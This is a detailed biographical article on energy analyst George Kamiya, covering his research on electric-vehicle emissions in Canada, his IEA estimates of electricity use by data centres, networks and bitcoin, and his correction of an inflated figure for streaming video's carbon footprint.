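# George Kamiya: career and work on the energy use of digital technology

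## Who is George Kamiya, and how did he become an energy analyst?

George Kamiya is an energy analyst who studies the electricity use and climate effects of digital technology. He is now Director of Climate Insights at the GSMA, the global trade association of mobile network operators, according to Reuben College's *George Kamiya*, a biography on the Oxford college's website. He became known earlier, at the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris, where he led the work on digitalisation, meaning the spread of digital devices, networks and computing through the economy, including the energy system. He left in 2022, though the text of the IEA's *George Kamiya* web page is still in the present tense, under the heading "Former Energy Policy Analyst".

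Kamiya's first degree was in marine biology. He worked in environmental management and regulation in Canada, and came to energy through graduate research on electric cars.

### The agency, its subject and its units

The IEA is an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics, forecasts and policy advice. Western governments founded it in 1974, after the 1973 oil embargo, to coordinate their emergency oil stocks. Its work now also covers electricity, energy efficiency, renewables and climate policy. It is an autonomous agency within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries also based in Paris. This is why some biographies of Kamiya give his former employer as "IEA/OECD".

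Most of the digital energy use he studied there occurs in equipment the public never sees. A data centre is a building or room of servers, storage and cooling equipment that runs digital services, including AI. Data transmission networks carry data between data centres and users through fixed and mobile equipment such as fibre-optic cables, routers, telephone exchanges and mobile masts. When someone watches a film online, a server sends the file, the network carries it and a television or phone displays it. Each step uses electricity, usually paid for by a different company, and no meter records the total.

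Analysts therefore have to estimate it. One way is to use a bottom-up model, counting the equipment and multiplying by the energy each unit uses. Another is to multiply the amount of service by its energy intensity, which is the energy used per unit of service, such as per gigabyte sent or per hour of video.

The basic unit is the kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour or a 10-watt LED bulb uses in a hundred hours. One kWh moves an electric car five or six kilometres. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh, roughly what 100,000 North American homes use in a year. The world uses about 30,000 TWh of electricity annually. Much of the trouble in this field starts with the large difference between the two units. If an analyst's estimate for one hour of an activity is off by a tenth of a kWh, the total for ten billion hours is off by a full TWh.

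### Marine biology, an airport and the Canadian government

Kamiya has a BSc in marine biology from the University of British Columbia and a master's degree in resource management from Simon Fraser University, according to Reuben College, which does not give the year of either degree. The college also says he worked on environmental policy and management for the Government of Canada and the Vancouver Airport Authority before joining the IEA.

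His biography for 4YFN, a start-up event held alongside the mobile industry's annual congress in Barcelona, names the government departments as Health Canada and Environment Canada. The Org's *George Kamiya*, an entry in an online staff directory, lists him as Environmental Analyst at the airport, Regulatory Development Officer at Health Canada, and Research Associate at Simon Fraser, but omits Environment Canada. None of these biographies dates the Canadian jobs, so it is unclear what order he held them in and which came before his master's degree. They also don't explain why a marine biologist moved into energy. His most likely route into energy was the master's programme, since Simon Fraser's School of Resource and Environmental Management takes in natural scientists and teaches them economics and policy.

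### The survey of car buyers

Kamiya's graduate research is much better documented than the jobs. According to Reuben College, it consisted of a large survey of new car buyers, which Kamiya led, and a model of how electric vehicles affect energy and emissions in the short and long run.

The survey belonged to the Canadian Plug-in Electric Vehicle Study, a project of Jonn Axsen's research team at Simon Fraser. Plug-in vehicles include battery-electric cars, which have no engine, and plug-in hybrids, which run on their battery for a limited distance and then burn gasoline. In 2013 the team conducted an online survey of 1,754 people in English-speaking Canada who had recently bought a new vehicle. A smaller group of British Columbians who already owned a plug-in car, whom the project called "pioneers", later answered a similar survey. Natural Resources Canada's *Powering Plug-In Electric Vehicles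 with Renewable Energy Supply in BC* lists the study's main report among the results of a project that received $844,000 in federal funding.

The questionnaire centred on a choice experiment. According to Green Car Reports, a motoring news site, the team showed each buyer conventional, hybrid, plug-in hybrid and battery-electric versions of a vehicle, with price differences based on real battery costs, and asked which they would buy. The plug-in hybrids had three electric ranges and the battery-electric cars had two, and the team ran the experiment at high and low prices to imitate the effect of a subsidy. About a third of the British Columbian buyers picked a plug-in hybrid, and fewer than 5% picked a battery-electric car. In follow-up interviews, 22 buyers discussed their choices, and people said they worried about range and wanted a backup engine.

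Owners answered very differently. Clean Energy Canada's *The Five Things You Need to Know About the Most Authoritative Study* reports that 96% of them chose some kind of plug-in, and more than half chose a battery-electric car. The organization takes this as a sign that familiarity overcomes range anxiety. It may, but people who had already bought an electric car were not a random sample. Axsen (2016), in *Understanding current and future potential PEV buyers*, showed that they were richer, better educated and keener on technology than the mainstream buyers.

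The mainstream buyers knew very little about the cars they were choosing between. Only 18% correctly said that an ordinary Toyota Prius runs on gasoline alone, and about a third knew how to fuel a Chevrolet Volt or a Nissan Leaf. Axsen's slides cite a 2013 preliminary report by Axsen, Bailey and Kamiya for these results, which is the earliest evidence of Kamiya's part in the project. He may well have run the survey from day to day, but Reuben College's word "led" needs some qualification, because the published credit is shared and Axsen's name comes first on both the preliminary report and the full 2015 report.

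Stated interest in buying a vehicle predicts sales poorly, and the team did not treat it as a forecast. Axsen and Michael Wolinetz, another Simon Fraser researcher, built a separate model that starts with the share of buyers who want a plug-in vehicle and multiplies it by the shares who can charge at home, who are familiar with the technology, and who can find a suitable model at a dealer. According to Green Car Reports, interest in British Columbia started at 32%. Lack of home charging cut it to 18%, vehicle type and dealers' stock to 10%, the narrow choice of makes and models to 4%, and unfamiliarity to 1%, which was the team's low-end estimate of plug-in vehicles' market share in 2020.

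Researchers have continued to use the 2013 sample as a baseline. Axsen's group repeated the survey in 2017 and found buyers about as confused as before. A 2025 paper listed on Simon Fraser University's *About us* page compares Canadian buyers from 2013 to 2023.

### What an electric car emits

Kamiya's own contribution is clearest in the emissions model. An electric car has no exhaust, but the power station that charges it may pollute heavily. In the early 2010s, Canadian provinces differed widely in how they generated electricity. British Columbia used almost entirely hydropower, Alberta relied largely on coal, and Ontario used a mix of sources, the largest of which was nuclear power.

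At its core, the calculation multiplies kilometres driven by kWh per kilometre and by grams of carbon dioxide per kWh. The last factor can change the result greatly, as some round numbers (for illustration, not from the study) show. A car that needs 0.2 kWh per kilometre causes 4 grams of emissions per kilometre on a hydropower grid at 20 grams per kWh, and 160 grams on a coal-heavy grid at 800. A comparable gasoline car causes about 230 grams, including emissions from refining the fuel. Kamiya's later work on digital services uses the same arithmetic, with hours of video or gigabytes of data in place of kilometres.

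The difficulty is deciding which emissions to count. A grid's average emissions are its total emissions divided by its total output. When a driver plugs in at seven in the evening, that average does not change much, but a particular power station raises its output to meet the extra demand, and the emissions from that increase are the marginal emissions. The set of power stations is fixed over one evening, but over twenty years a large fleet of electric cars leads utilities to build new plants, which may be wind farms or gas turbines. A short-run figure can therefore mislead a government deciding whether to back electric cars for decades.

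The project published its first results in its 2015 report, *Electrifying Vehicles*, which lists Kamiya among its authors. According to Clean Energy Canada, the researchers used the emissions of the marginal electricity supply at the hours when owners were most likely to charge. Electrical Industry's *Study Assesses Canada’s Potential EV Market* gives the resulting cuts in emissions for the three provinces.

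Kamiya published the full analysis in 2019 as first author, with Axsen and the engineer Curran Crawford. The abstract, which appears in Electric Autonomy's *Modeling the GHG emissions intensity of plug-in electric vehicles* (2019), describes two studies. For the short term, the researchers used the 1,754 survey responses on vehicle preferences, driving patterns and charging access to simulate when plug-in cars would draw power in 2015. For the long term, they ran CIMS, an energy-economy model from Simon Fraser, to 2050. CIMS tracks vehicles, buildings and power plants as they wear out and their owners replace them.

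| Province | Cut against conventional cars, 2015 report (Electrical Industry) | Cut against gasoline cars, 2019 paper (Electric Autonomy) | Fall in plug-in cars' own emissions, 2015 to 2050, 2019 paper (Electric Autonomy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 80–98% | 78–98% | 40–52% |
| Ontario | 58–70% | 58–92% | 36–46% |
| Alberta | 45% | 34–41% | 57–74% |

Alberta is the test case, and the estimate there became less favourable to electric cars between the report and the paper. In 2015, Clean Energy Canada wrote that electric cars on Alberta's coal-reliant grid were about half as polluting as conventional cars, and cleaner than hybrids. On the 2019 figures, they were closer to two-thirds as polluting. An ordinary hybrid uses perhaps a quarter to a third less fuel than a conventional car, so electric cars were by then only slightly cleaner than hybrids, if at all.

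The case for electric cars in Alberta depends on the long-run results. The last column compares plug-in cars with earlier plug-in cars, so emissions fall most where the grid was dirtiest to begin with. Multiplying the 2019 paper's two ranges for Alberta suggests that a plug-in car in 2050 would emit roughly 15 to 28% as much as a gasoline car in 2015, though this estimate is crude because the ranges come from different models. Kamiya, Axsen and Crawford concluded from results like these that governments seeking deep emissions cuts may want to support electric cars even where electricity is still carbon-intensive.

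That conclusion depends on the grids getting cleaner. In the simulations, the carbon intensity of electricity falls by at least a third by 2050, which looks cautious for Alberta in hindsight, since the province stopped burning coal for power in 2024. The conclusion is also based on "well-to-wheels" figures, which cover producing and using the fuel or electricity but not manufacturing the car. Making a large battery emits a good deal of carbon, so a full life-cycle comparison would be somewhat less favorable to electric cars, especially in Alberta, where the short-run saving was smallest.

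### Arrival in Paris, and departure

Kamiya had been at the IEA for years when the 2019 paper came out. The Org lists him there from September 2014 to October 2022, and at the GSMA from March 2023. Institutional pages are consistent with these dates, but none gives the months.

The best check is OECD's *George Kamiya*, a speaker biography for COP27, the United Nations climate conference of November 2022. It describes him as "International Energy Agency (former)" and as having led the digitalisation work "until recently", and it mentions "his eight years at the IEA". Counting back eight years from autumn 2022 gives autumn 2014. The sources agree, but they may not be independent, since speakers usually supply their own biographies and staff directories often draw on what people post about themselves.

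4YFN describes the eight years as time "at the IEA and OECD", and The Org lists "Energy Policy Analyst at OECD" as a separate, earlier role. This is probably his IEA job listed under the parent organisation's name, because the IEA's own page also gives his title as "Energy Policy Analyst". If it was a different job, either he reached Paris before September 2014 or he spent part of the eight years outside the agency.

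Kamiya's departure from the IEA can be dated to within a few weeks or months. He had left by November 2022, and both Reuben College and 4YFN date his move to the GSMA to 2023. He joined the IEA in 2014, but only the directory gives the month as September. His Canadian research continued to appear after he moved. *Electrifying Vehicles* came out in the summer of 2015, and in May 2016 Axsen, who had taught Kamiya, presented the survey at an IEA workshop on transport and behaviour.

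## What did he do at the International Energy Agency?

At the IEA, Kamiya mainly studied how much energy digital technology uses and how it changes energy use elsewhere. According to the IEA's page on him, he also did modelling and policy work on critical minerals, cybersecurity and new mobility services such as ride-hailing. According to a biography on the website of Climate Change AI, a network of researchers who apply machine learning to climate problems, he co-ordinated Tracking Clean Energy Progress. In that series, the IEA assesses whether several dozen technologies and sectors are changing fast enough to meet climate goals.

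The biographies also mention contributions to flagship reports such as the *World Energy Outlook*. IEA reports are collective work, and "contributed" can mean a chapter or a few comments, so it is hard to tell how much of the agency's work on minerals was his. *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2022), a revised version of a 2021 report, was the main result of that work. In its foreword Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, thanks a team that Tae-Yoon Kim led under Tim Gould. The team estimated that an electric car needs six times the minerals of a conventional one, and that meeting the goals of the Paris climate agreement would quadruple clean energy technologies' demand for minerals by 2040. New mines had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production, so supply could easily fall behind. Kamiya's Canadian research had left out car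 manufacturing, which is where these minerals matter.

### The 2017 report

Birol set up an agency-wide working group on digitalisation in 2016. In 2017 the group produced *Digitalization & Energy*, the IEA's first comprehensive study of the subject, which Dave Turk and Laura Cozzi designed and directed. Kamiya's biographies describe him as "a lead author" of the study. According to its credits, he and Eric Masanet led the chapter on the energy use of information and communications technology, and he handled transport in the chapter on energy demand.

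For transport, the question was whether self-driving, connected cars would save energy. They can drive more efficiently and make sharing easier, but if travel becomes cheap and effortless, people will probably travel more. In his slides *Digital technologies, energy, and climate*, Kamiya (2019) later presented estimates by Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby that energy demand from road transport could either halve or double.

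The technology chapter was more definite, at least about data centres. Kamiya and Masanet's team estimated that data centres used 194 TWh in 2014, about 1% of the world's electricity. The team expected this to grow by 3%, to 200 TWh, in 2020, while workloads, a measure of the computing that data centres do, tripled.

To get these numbers, the team extended a bottom-up model of American data centres from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to the whole world, using counts of servers and storage from Cisco, a maker of network equipment. The technology industry had vetted the American model thoroughly. The extension was weaker because it applied American assumptions about equipment to countries with much less data, and because Cisco supplied the figures for both the existing stock and the forecast growth.

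For data transmission networks, the IEA estimated 185 TWh in 2015, about two-thirds of it in mobile networks. Sending a gigabyte over a 2G network could take more than 100 times as much electricity as sending it over a fixed line, while 4G took roughly four times as much. The team gave two scenarios for 2021. If efficiency improved by 10% a year, networks would use about 320 TWh, 70% more than in 2015. If it improved by 20% a year, they would use about 160 TWh, less than in 2015. After six years, energy per gigabyte would fall to 53% of its starting level at the slower rate and 26% at the faster one, so both results imply that traffic slightly more than triples. Whether consumption rose or fell therefore depended on a difference in annual improvement that nobody could measure well.

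### How electricity use stayed flat

Energy per workload must fall by about two-thirds in six years, or about 16% a year, for workloads to triple while electricity use rises by 3%.

Part of the fall came from servers and storage drives that did more work per kWh, and from virtualisation software, which let one physical server do jobs that had previously occupied several, each idle much of the time. This is why the team expected only 22% more servers to handle three times the work.

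The rest came from companies closing small server rooms and renting capacity in "hyperscale" data centres, the very large ones that firms such as Amazon and Google run. Engineers measure a data centre's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. The best hyperscale centres have a PUE of about 1.1, meaning they use 0.1 kWh for cooling and power supply per kWh of computing. Moving the same work to one of these centres from a server room with a PUE of 2 (a round number for illustration) cuts electricity use by about 45%, even if the servers are no more efficient.

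A company can only make that move once, though, and PUE cannot fall below 1, so some of the savings that kept the total flat were bound to run out.

According to the IEA commentary *Data centres and energy* (2019), data centres used around 200 TWh in 2018, the same as in 2015, while internet traffic tripled and workloads more than doubled. The commentary is credited to Oskar Kvarnström, another IEA analyst, but Kamiya showed the same trend in his slides that December. Both were arguing against much more alarming forecasts, and the commentary cites a headline that a "tsunami of data" could consume a fifth of global electricity by 2025.

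The flat trend in electricity use came from a model, however. No one had measured how much the world's data centres used in 2015 or 2018, so the finding's accuracy depended on assumptions about equipment and efficiency. The global total also didn't show demand on local grids, where a single hyperscale centre can need 100 to 150 megawatts. Ireland's grid operator expected data centres and other large users to take almost 30% of the country's electricity by 2028.

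### Bitcoin

In mid-2019 Kamiya also checked predictions in news reports that bitcoin would use as much electricity as the whole United States in 2019 and all the energy the world produces in 2020. He is the only author credited on the resulting IEA commentary, *Bitcoin energy use* (2019).

Computers called miners, rather than a bank, verify bitcoin payments. They compete to solve a puzzle by guessing, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the shared record and earns new coins. When the price of bitcoin rises, miners add machines, and the network makes the puzzle harder so that a block still takes ten minutes. Using more electricity therefore doesn't process more payments, which is why Kamiya thought it meaningless to compare bitcoin with Visa by energy per transaction.

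Kamiya built his estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use from the bottom up, starting with the network's known rate of guessing. About two-thirds of miners used one series of machine, the Antminer S9, which needs 0.1 joules per billion guesses. If every machine had been that efficient, the network would have used 31 TWh in 2018. Data from Chinese mining facilities suggested that cooling and other overheads made up 30% of electricity use, so he divided 31 by 0.7 to get roughly 45 TWh. A separate peer-reviewed estimate was 45.8 TWh. The figure the press quoted most came from the website Digiconomist, which started from miners' revenue and assumed that they spent 60% of it on electricity at five cents per kWh. Kamiya noted that critics thought this figure too high.

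He put bitcoin's emissions at 10 to 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.03 to 0.06% of the energy-related total. Journalists found this reassuring, as in Axios' *Don't panic about Bitcoin's energy consumption* (2019). The emissions figure is less certain than the electricity figure because it depends on most mining running on renewable power, above all hydropower in the Chinese province of Sichuan. Kamiya thought some of this hydropower might otherwise go to waste. Mining added almost no emissions where that was true, but where the grid could have sent the hydropower to other customers, a coal plant probably made up the difference. He had faced the same problem of marginal emissions with electric cars.

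Kamiya was right about the apocalyptic forecasts. He also warned that bitcoin's consumption would be much higher in 2019. It kept rising, and he later put it at 105 TWh for 2021, more than double the 2018 estimate.

### The tracking page

That later figure comes from the IEA's tracking page on data centres and networks, part of the series that Kamiya co-ordinated. The page tracked electricity use, internet traffic and emissions, and graded the sector's progress towards the IEA's scenario for net zero emissions by 2050. Kamiya was the sole lead author of the 2022 edition of *Data Centres and Data Transmission Networks* (Kamiya, 2022). He had left the IEA by the 2023 edition, which Vida Rozite led, but he commented on it as an outside reviewer while at the GSMA.

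| | 2015 (Kamiya) | 2021 (Kamiya) | 2022 (IEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, without cryptocurrency (TWh) | 200 | 220–320 | 240–340 |
| Data transmission networks (TWh) | 220 | 260–340 | 260–360 |
| Cryptocurrency mining (TWh) | 4 | 100–140 | 100–150 |
| Data centre workloads (millions) | 180 | 650 | 800 |
| Internet traffic (billion terabytes) | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

In 2022 data centres and networks received the grade "More efforts needed", the middle of three. They had caused about 300 million tonnes of emissions in 2020, including emissions from making the equipment, and that total had to halve by 2030.

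By this time the wording had changed from "flat" to "grown only moderately", and the estimates ranged widely, with data centres using 10% to 60% more electricity in 2021 than in 2015. In 2019 the IEA had expected no growth to 2021, so its projection was anywhere from slightly to more than a third too low. Kamiya attributed the uncertainty to a lack of comprehensive data on what the world's operators used. The starting figures had also changed, with the 2015 figure for networks given as 185 TWh in the 2017 report and 220 TWh in this one.

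The most important number on the page was the growth in large data centres' electricity use, which was 10 to 30% a year. Total use can stay flat for a while despite such growth if other centres use less. If large centres use 50 TWh, rising by 20% a year, and the rest use 150 TWh, falling by 7% a year, the total is still about 200 TWh after one year, but about 230 after five and 380 after ten. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the flat period could have ended without any new technology, because there were fewer inefficient server rooms left to close.

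Kamiya also looked at machine learning, a kind of AI in which computers learn from data. At Facebook, the computing needed to train models was growing by 150% a year and that needed to run them by 105%, while its data centres' energy use rose by 40%. Google reported that machine learning accounted for only 10 to 15% of its energy use. From this he concluded that it was unclear how fast machine learning's overall energy use was growing. He expected data centres' total energy use to keep growing moderately for the next few years and called the longer term highly uncertain.

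### After the AI boom

Growth turned out to be rapid. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), for which Kamiya was a peer reviewer, estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year, and projects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Consumption at data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50% in 2025. Going from Kamiya's range for 2021 to 485 TWh in 2025 implies growth of between 11 and 22% a year, though the comparison is rough because the agency has changed its methods over the years.

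This doesn't refute his explanation of the 2010s. Efficiency is still improving, and for AI it is improving faster than ever. The IEA finds that energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold annually in recent years. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But demand grew faster than efficiency as people also began to use AI to generate videos, reason through problems and carry out long tasks as an agent, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query.

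Kamiya had seen that this might happen. His slides for the UN climate conference in November 2017, also titled *Digitalization & Energy*, covered only five years, over which efficiency gains "could keep energy demand largely in check". That was about right. In December 2019 he listed his doubts about the longer term, including a slowdown in computing efficiency, limits to the shift to hyperscale centres, and new demand from AI. In a 2020 commentary on streaming video, he wrote that efficiency gains might not keep pace with demand. But he got the timing wrong, because in his 2022 page, just before ChatGPT appeared, he still expected moderate growth.

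The forecasts he argued against did much worse. His 2019 slides compare published projections of data centres' electricity use in 2030. The highest is nearly 8,000 TWh, about eight times what the IEA now expects. The forecast that data centres would use a fifth of global electricity by 2025 was also far too high, as their actual share that year was about 1.6%.

### AI's three effects on emissions

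In June 2022, a few months before he left the agency, Kamiya and five academics published a paper in *Nature Climate Change* on how machine learning affects greenhouse gas emissions. Lynn Kaack of the Hertie School, a university in Berlin, was the first author and Kamiya the fourth, so the paper's framework was not mainly his. According to the Hertie School (2022), the framework sorts the effects into three categories.

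Computing is the one closest to Kamiya's IEA work. It covers the electricity used to train and run a model, and the emissions from making the servers. Kaack and her co-authors thought this impact was small at the time. They estimated that large data centres produced 0.1 to 0.2% of global emissions and that machine learning was probably less than a quarter of those centres' work, which implies that it caused at most about 0.05% of global emissions.

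The immediate effects of applying AI come next, and they can lower or raise emissions. A system that controls a building's heating and cooling more precisely cuts emissions, while one that helps an oil company find and extract oil more cheaply is likely to raise them.

System-level effects are changes in how people live and what the economy produces. The paper's clearest example is self-driving cars, which raise the same question as Kamiya's transport work in 2017. They may use less fuel per kilometre, but people may travel further or take a car instead of a train.

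Kaack and her co-authors argued that the effects that are easiest to measure are not necessarily the largest. An operator can meter a data centre's electricity use, but nobody can directly measure how many extra journeys people make because of AI. In 2022 the argument rested mostly on reasoning, because the only overall estimates of AI's benefits came from companies that sold AI or advised on it, and they did not fully disclose their methods.

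The IEA's 2026 figures strengthen the argument. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what it expects data centres to use in 2030. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the savings. Both estimates are far less certain than the electricity use of data centres, because the savings depend on companies adopting AI much more widely and the growth effect depends on economic modelling. Data centres' electricity use is itself less certain than it should be. On his tracking page in 2022, Kamiya asked technology companies to publish timely, comprehensive data on their energy use, and the IEA was still asking for such data in 2026.

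## What did his check of streaming video's carbon footprint show?

Kamiya found that a widely quoted figure for the emissions from watching Netflix was about 90 times too high. A mix-up between bits and bytes had inflated it eightfold, and most of the remaining error came from outdated assumptions about the electricity use of data networks. He also corrected his own first estimate, cutting it by more than half within a year.

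The figure came from The Shift Project, a French think tank that campaigns for a low-carbon economy. In July 2019 it estimated that online video had caused more than 300 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2018. That October, one of its staff told the news agency AFP that half an hour of video emits 1.6 kg of CO2, as much as driving 3.9 miles. The *New York Post*, CBC and others repeated the claim as a fact about Netflix.

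Kamiya responded in *Factcheck* (2020), published on the climate news site Carbon Brief on 25 February. His employer, the IEA, republished the article in March as a commentary, *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020). He revised the Carbon Brief version in November and the IEA version in December.

### Bits and bytes

Internet speeds are usually measured in megabits per second and file sizes in megabytes, and a byte is eight bits. The Shift Project assumed that video streams at 3 megabits per second. An hour at that rate is 10,800 megabits, or 1.35 gigabytes (GB). But its spreadsheet treated the 3 as megabytes per second, so an hour of video came to 10.8 GB, more than three times what high-definition Netflix needs.

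The Shift Project's figures implied that an hour of streaming video transferred 10.8 GB of data, used 6.1 kWh and emitted 3.2 kg of CO2. Kamiya worked out from the published numbers that the think tank had confused bits with bytes, and it later confirmed the error. Correcting it lowers the estimate to about 0.78 kWh per hour, which is still ten times Kamiya's own final estimate.

### The other assumptions

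For data centres, Kamiya started with the 0.45 TWh of electricity Netflix reported using in 2019. Its 167 million subscribers each watched about two hours a day, or 122 billion hours a year in total, which works out at less than 0.004 kWh per hour. He concluded that The Shift Project had overestimated the energy intensity of data centres 35-fold.

He estimated that The Shift Project had overstated network energy use about 50-fold. For mobile networks, for example, it had assumed 0.9 kWh per GB, while recent peer-reviewed estimates for 4G were 0.1 to 0.2 kWh per GB.

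By contrast, The Shift Project underestimated the electricity used by viewing devices by a factor of about four. It assumed that people watched half of all video on phones and half on laptops, but 70% of Netflix viewing was on televisions, and a 50-inch LED set uses about 100 times as much electricity as a phone.

Kamiya estimated that an hour of streaming video uses 0.077 kWh and emits 36 grams of CO2. Devices use 72% of the electricity, networks 23% and data centres 5%. His totals imply a carbon intensity of about 468 grams per kWh, roughly the world average at the time. The Shift Project had used 519 grams, so the difference in carbon intensity explains very little of the gap between the two estimates. Kamiya estimated that watching a half-hour show emits as much as driving 100 metres, or 10 metres in France, where most electricity is low-carbon.

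The best way to cut these emissions depends on how much of the electricity devices use. In The Shift Project's model, they used less than 2%, so the remedy was to send less data. Devices had a larger share in Kamiya's model, so viewers would do better to use a smaller or more efficient screen.

One of his comparisons was unfair. He pointed out that The Shift Project's corrected figure implied that Netflix streaming used 94 TWh a year, 200 times the 0.45 TWh Netflix reported. But Netflix's figure left out the electricity used by networks and viewers' televisions, which makes up 95% of the total in his own estimate.

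### From 82 grams to 36

In February 2020, Kamiya estimated that streaming video used 0.12 to 0.24 kWh per hour, with a central figure of 82 grams of CO2. Like The Shift Project, he calculated network electricity use per gigabyte, but with lower values. By the end of the year he had decided this method was unsuitable for video, after new research by Jens Malmodin of the telecoms equipment maker Ericsson.

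Network equipment draws almost as much power when idle as when busy. Dividing its electricity use by the data it carries gives a correct average, but wrongly implies that twice the data needs twice the electricity. Carbon Trust's *Carbon impact of video streaming* (2021), a white paper from a London climate consultancy, sets out Malmodin's alternative. A fixed broadband line needs about 6.5 watts of network power at all times, plus roughly 0.03 watts for each megabit per second. Netflix's average stream of 4.1 megabits per second therefore uses about 6.6 watts, and an ultra-high-definition stream, with nearly four times the data, uses about 7. Data rate matters much more on 4G, where each extra megabit per second adds around 1.5 watts, but Kamiya assumed that only 5% of viewing used mobile networks.

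He therefore switched to network energy per hour of viewing. The Shift Project took his February figure for networks to be 0.058 kWh per GB, or 0.11 kWh an hour at Netflix's average of 1.9 GB an hour. His new figure was about 0.018 kWh an hour. That change explains nearly all of the cut from 82 grams to 36. Most of the rest comes from a higher estimate of viewing hours, which lowered the estimate of Netflix's electricity use per hour.

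A weakness of the new method is that the power networks draw when idle still has to be assigned to users, and the Carbon Trust noted that nobody had yet shown that Malmodin's model, scaled up, covers all the electricity networks use. Operators also build networks for peak demand, so more video in the evening can lead them to install more equipment. As with electric cars, the short-run effect of extra use on electricity demand may be smaller than the long-run effect.

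### The Shift Project's reply

The Shift Project replied in June 2020. In *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?*, Efoui Hess and Geist (2020) accepted the error and corrected the figure to 0.4 kg per hour. They explained that a colleague had worked out the 1.6 kg during the AFP interview, using a spreadsheet not designed for such questions, and that he had meant it as an average for all online video. Kamiya attributed the figure to the July 2019 report, and still does in his revised article, although it does not appear in that report.

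They attributed nearly 90% of the gap to the bit/byte error. That is true in absolute terms, since the correction removes 1.4 of the 1.6 kg, but the corrected figure is still 11 times Kamiya's final one. They rightly identified network energy per gigabyte as the main remaining disagreement. When they put his February value into their own model, the result fell within his February range.

Kamiya's scenarios differed by a factor of 32, mostly because they covered different ways of watching video. The lowest was a phone playing standard definition over Wi-Fi, and the highest was a phone playing ultra-high definition over 4G. Efoui Hess and Geist also stressed this difference, but treated it as uncertainty.

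Their best point was that correcting the error changed their global total by only about 1%. They had calculated that total from the volume of data, and used the bitrate just to work out how long devices were on.

Total emissions from streaming worldwide can be roughly reconstructed. The Shift Project put electricity use at about 500 TWh for data centres and 478 TWh for networks. Online video made up 60% of data traffic, according to Keilbach (2025) in *(Non)Knowing the Environmental Impact of Video Streaming*. Assigning video 60% of the electricity, at 519 grams of CO2 per kWh, gives about 305 million tonnes. The same calculation with the IEA's totals at the time, about 200 TWh for data centres and 250 TWh for networks, gives about 140 million tonnes. Excluding screens, the two sides' figures for worldwide streaming emissions therefore differed by a factor of a little over two, far less than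 their figures for an hour of Netflix.

### The dispute with Simon Fraser

Kamiya's harshest critics were at Simon Fraser University, where he had taken his master's degree. Laura Marks, a media scholar there, ran a project on streaming's carbon footprint with the engineer Stephen Makonin. The project's website, *Tackling the Carbon Footprint of Streaming Media*, states that engineering research confirms The Shift Project's estimate that streaming causes over 1% of global greenhouse gas emissions. The Shift Project's estimate was in fact lower than 1%, since its 300 million tonnes was about 0.9% of energy-related CO2 in 2018 and closer to 0.6% of all greenhouse gases.

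The project's reply to Kamiya, SFU's *Why did the International Energy Association attack The Shift Project?*, calls his article mean-spirited and objects that Netflix is unusually efficient because it stores its films close to viewers. This is a fair objection to using his figure for all video, but it doesn't change the result much. Data centres are only 5% of his total, so even if they used ten times as much electricity, the total would rise by less than half.

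The SFU team also accused him of multiplying all of The Shift Project's results by eight, saying the error affected only devices. According to The Shift Project itself, that was true only of the global total. In the half-hour figure, the error inflated the electricity used by networks, and that figure was already wrong when AFP published it.

Marks and four co-authors had published their own calculator in 2020. Kamiya noted that it gave 2.68 tonnes of CO2 for 35 hours of high-definition video, or 77 kg per hour, more than 2,100 times his estimate. In April 2021, Marks, Clark and colleagues published *Correction*, which changed one line of the calculator from 0.007 tonnes of CO2 per kWh to 0.0007.

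The correction changes the figure Kamiya used. The calculator's range for high definition is 1.9 to 2.55 GB per hour, and multiplying the midpoint by its 4.91 kWh per GB gives 10.9 kWh. That comes to the 77 kg he quoted at the mistaken 7 kg per kWh, but 7.7 kg at the corrected 0.7 kg. His estimate is about 210 times lower, rather than 2,100 times. He made the comparison before the correction came out, but both versions of his article still give the old number.

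Even 7.7 kg is not credible. At 4.91 kWh per GB, the internet traffic that The Shift Project estimated for 2017 would have needed about 6,800 TWh, around a quarter of the world's electricity. According to SFU's own website, all information and communication technology uses no more than 7%.

### The Carbon Trust and company data

The Carbon Trust estimated in June 2021 that an hour of streaming in Europe emits about 55 grams (56 in its detailed breakdown), compared with Kamiya's 36. Its electricity figure is almost two and a half times his, but the emissions figures are closer because Europe's grid is cleaner than the world average. With the grid emissions rate Kamiya used, the Carbon Trust's estimate would be 88 grams.

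| Per hour of video | The Shift Project, corrected | Kamiya, revised | Carbon Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres (kWh) | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Networks (kWh) | 0.66 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Home router (kWh) | not separate | not separate | 0.071 |
| Viewing devices (kWh) | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.096 |
| Total (kWh) | 0.77 | 0.077 | 0.188 |
| Carbon intensity (g per kWh) | 519 | 468 | 298 |
| CO2 (g) | 400 | 36 | 56 |

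The breakdown for The Shift Project is approximate because it is derived from published totals and ratios. The gaps for data centres and networks are smaller here than Kamiya's figures of 35 and 50, which fit a comparison per gigabyte. An hourly comparison narrows the gaps because Netflix sends more data per hour than The Shift Project assumed.

Most of the difference between Kamiya's estimate and the Carbon Trust's comes from the home router. For its main estimate, the Carbon Trust allocated routers' electricity by data use, so streaming, which uses a lot of data, was also assigned much of the electricity routers use while idle.

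Judith Keilbach, a media scholar at Utrecht University, objects that such estimates depend on companies with a stake in the results. Netflix provided seed funding for the white paper, though the Carbon Trust kept editorial control. The paper also thanks Kamiya and Malmodin for their help, so it is not an independent check on their work. Kamiya himself took the bitrates, the mix of devices and the data centre electricity from Netflix, and the network figures from an Ericsson researcher.

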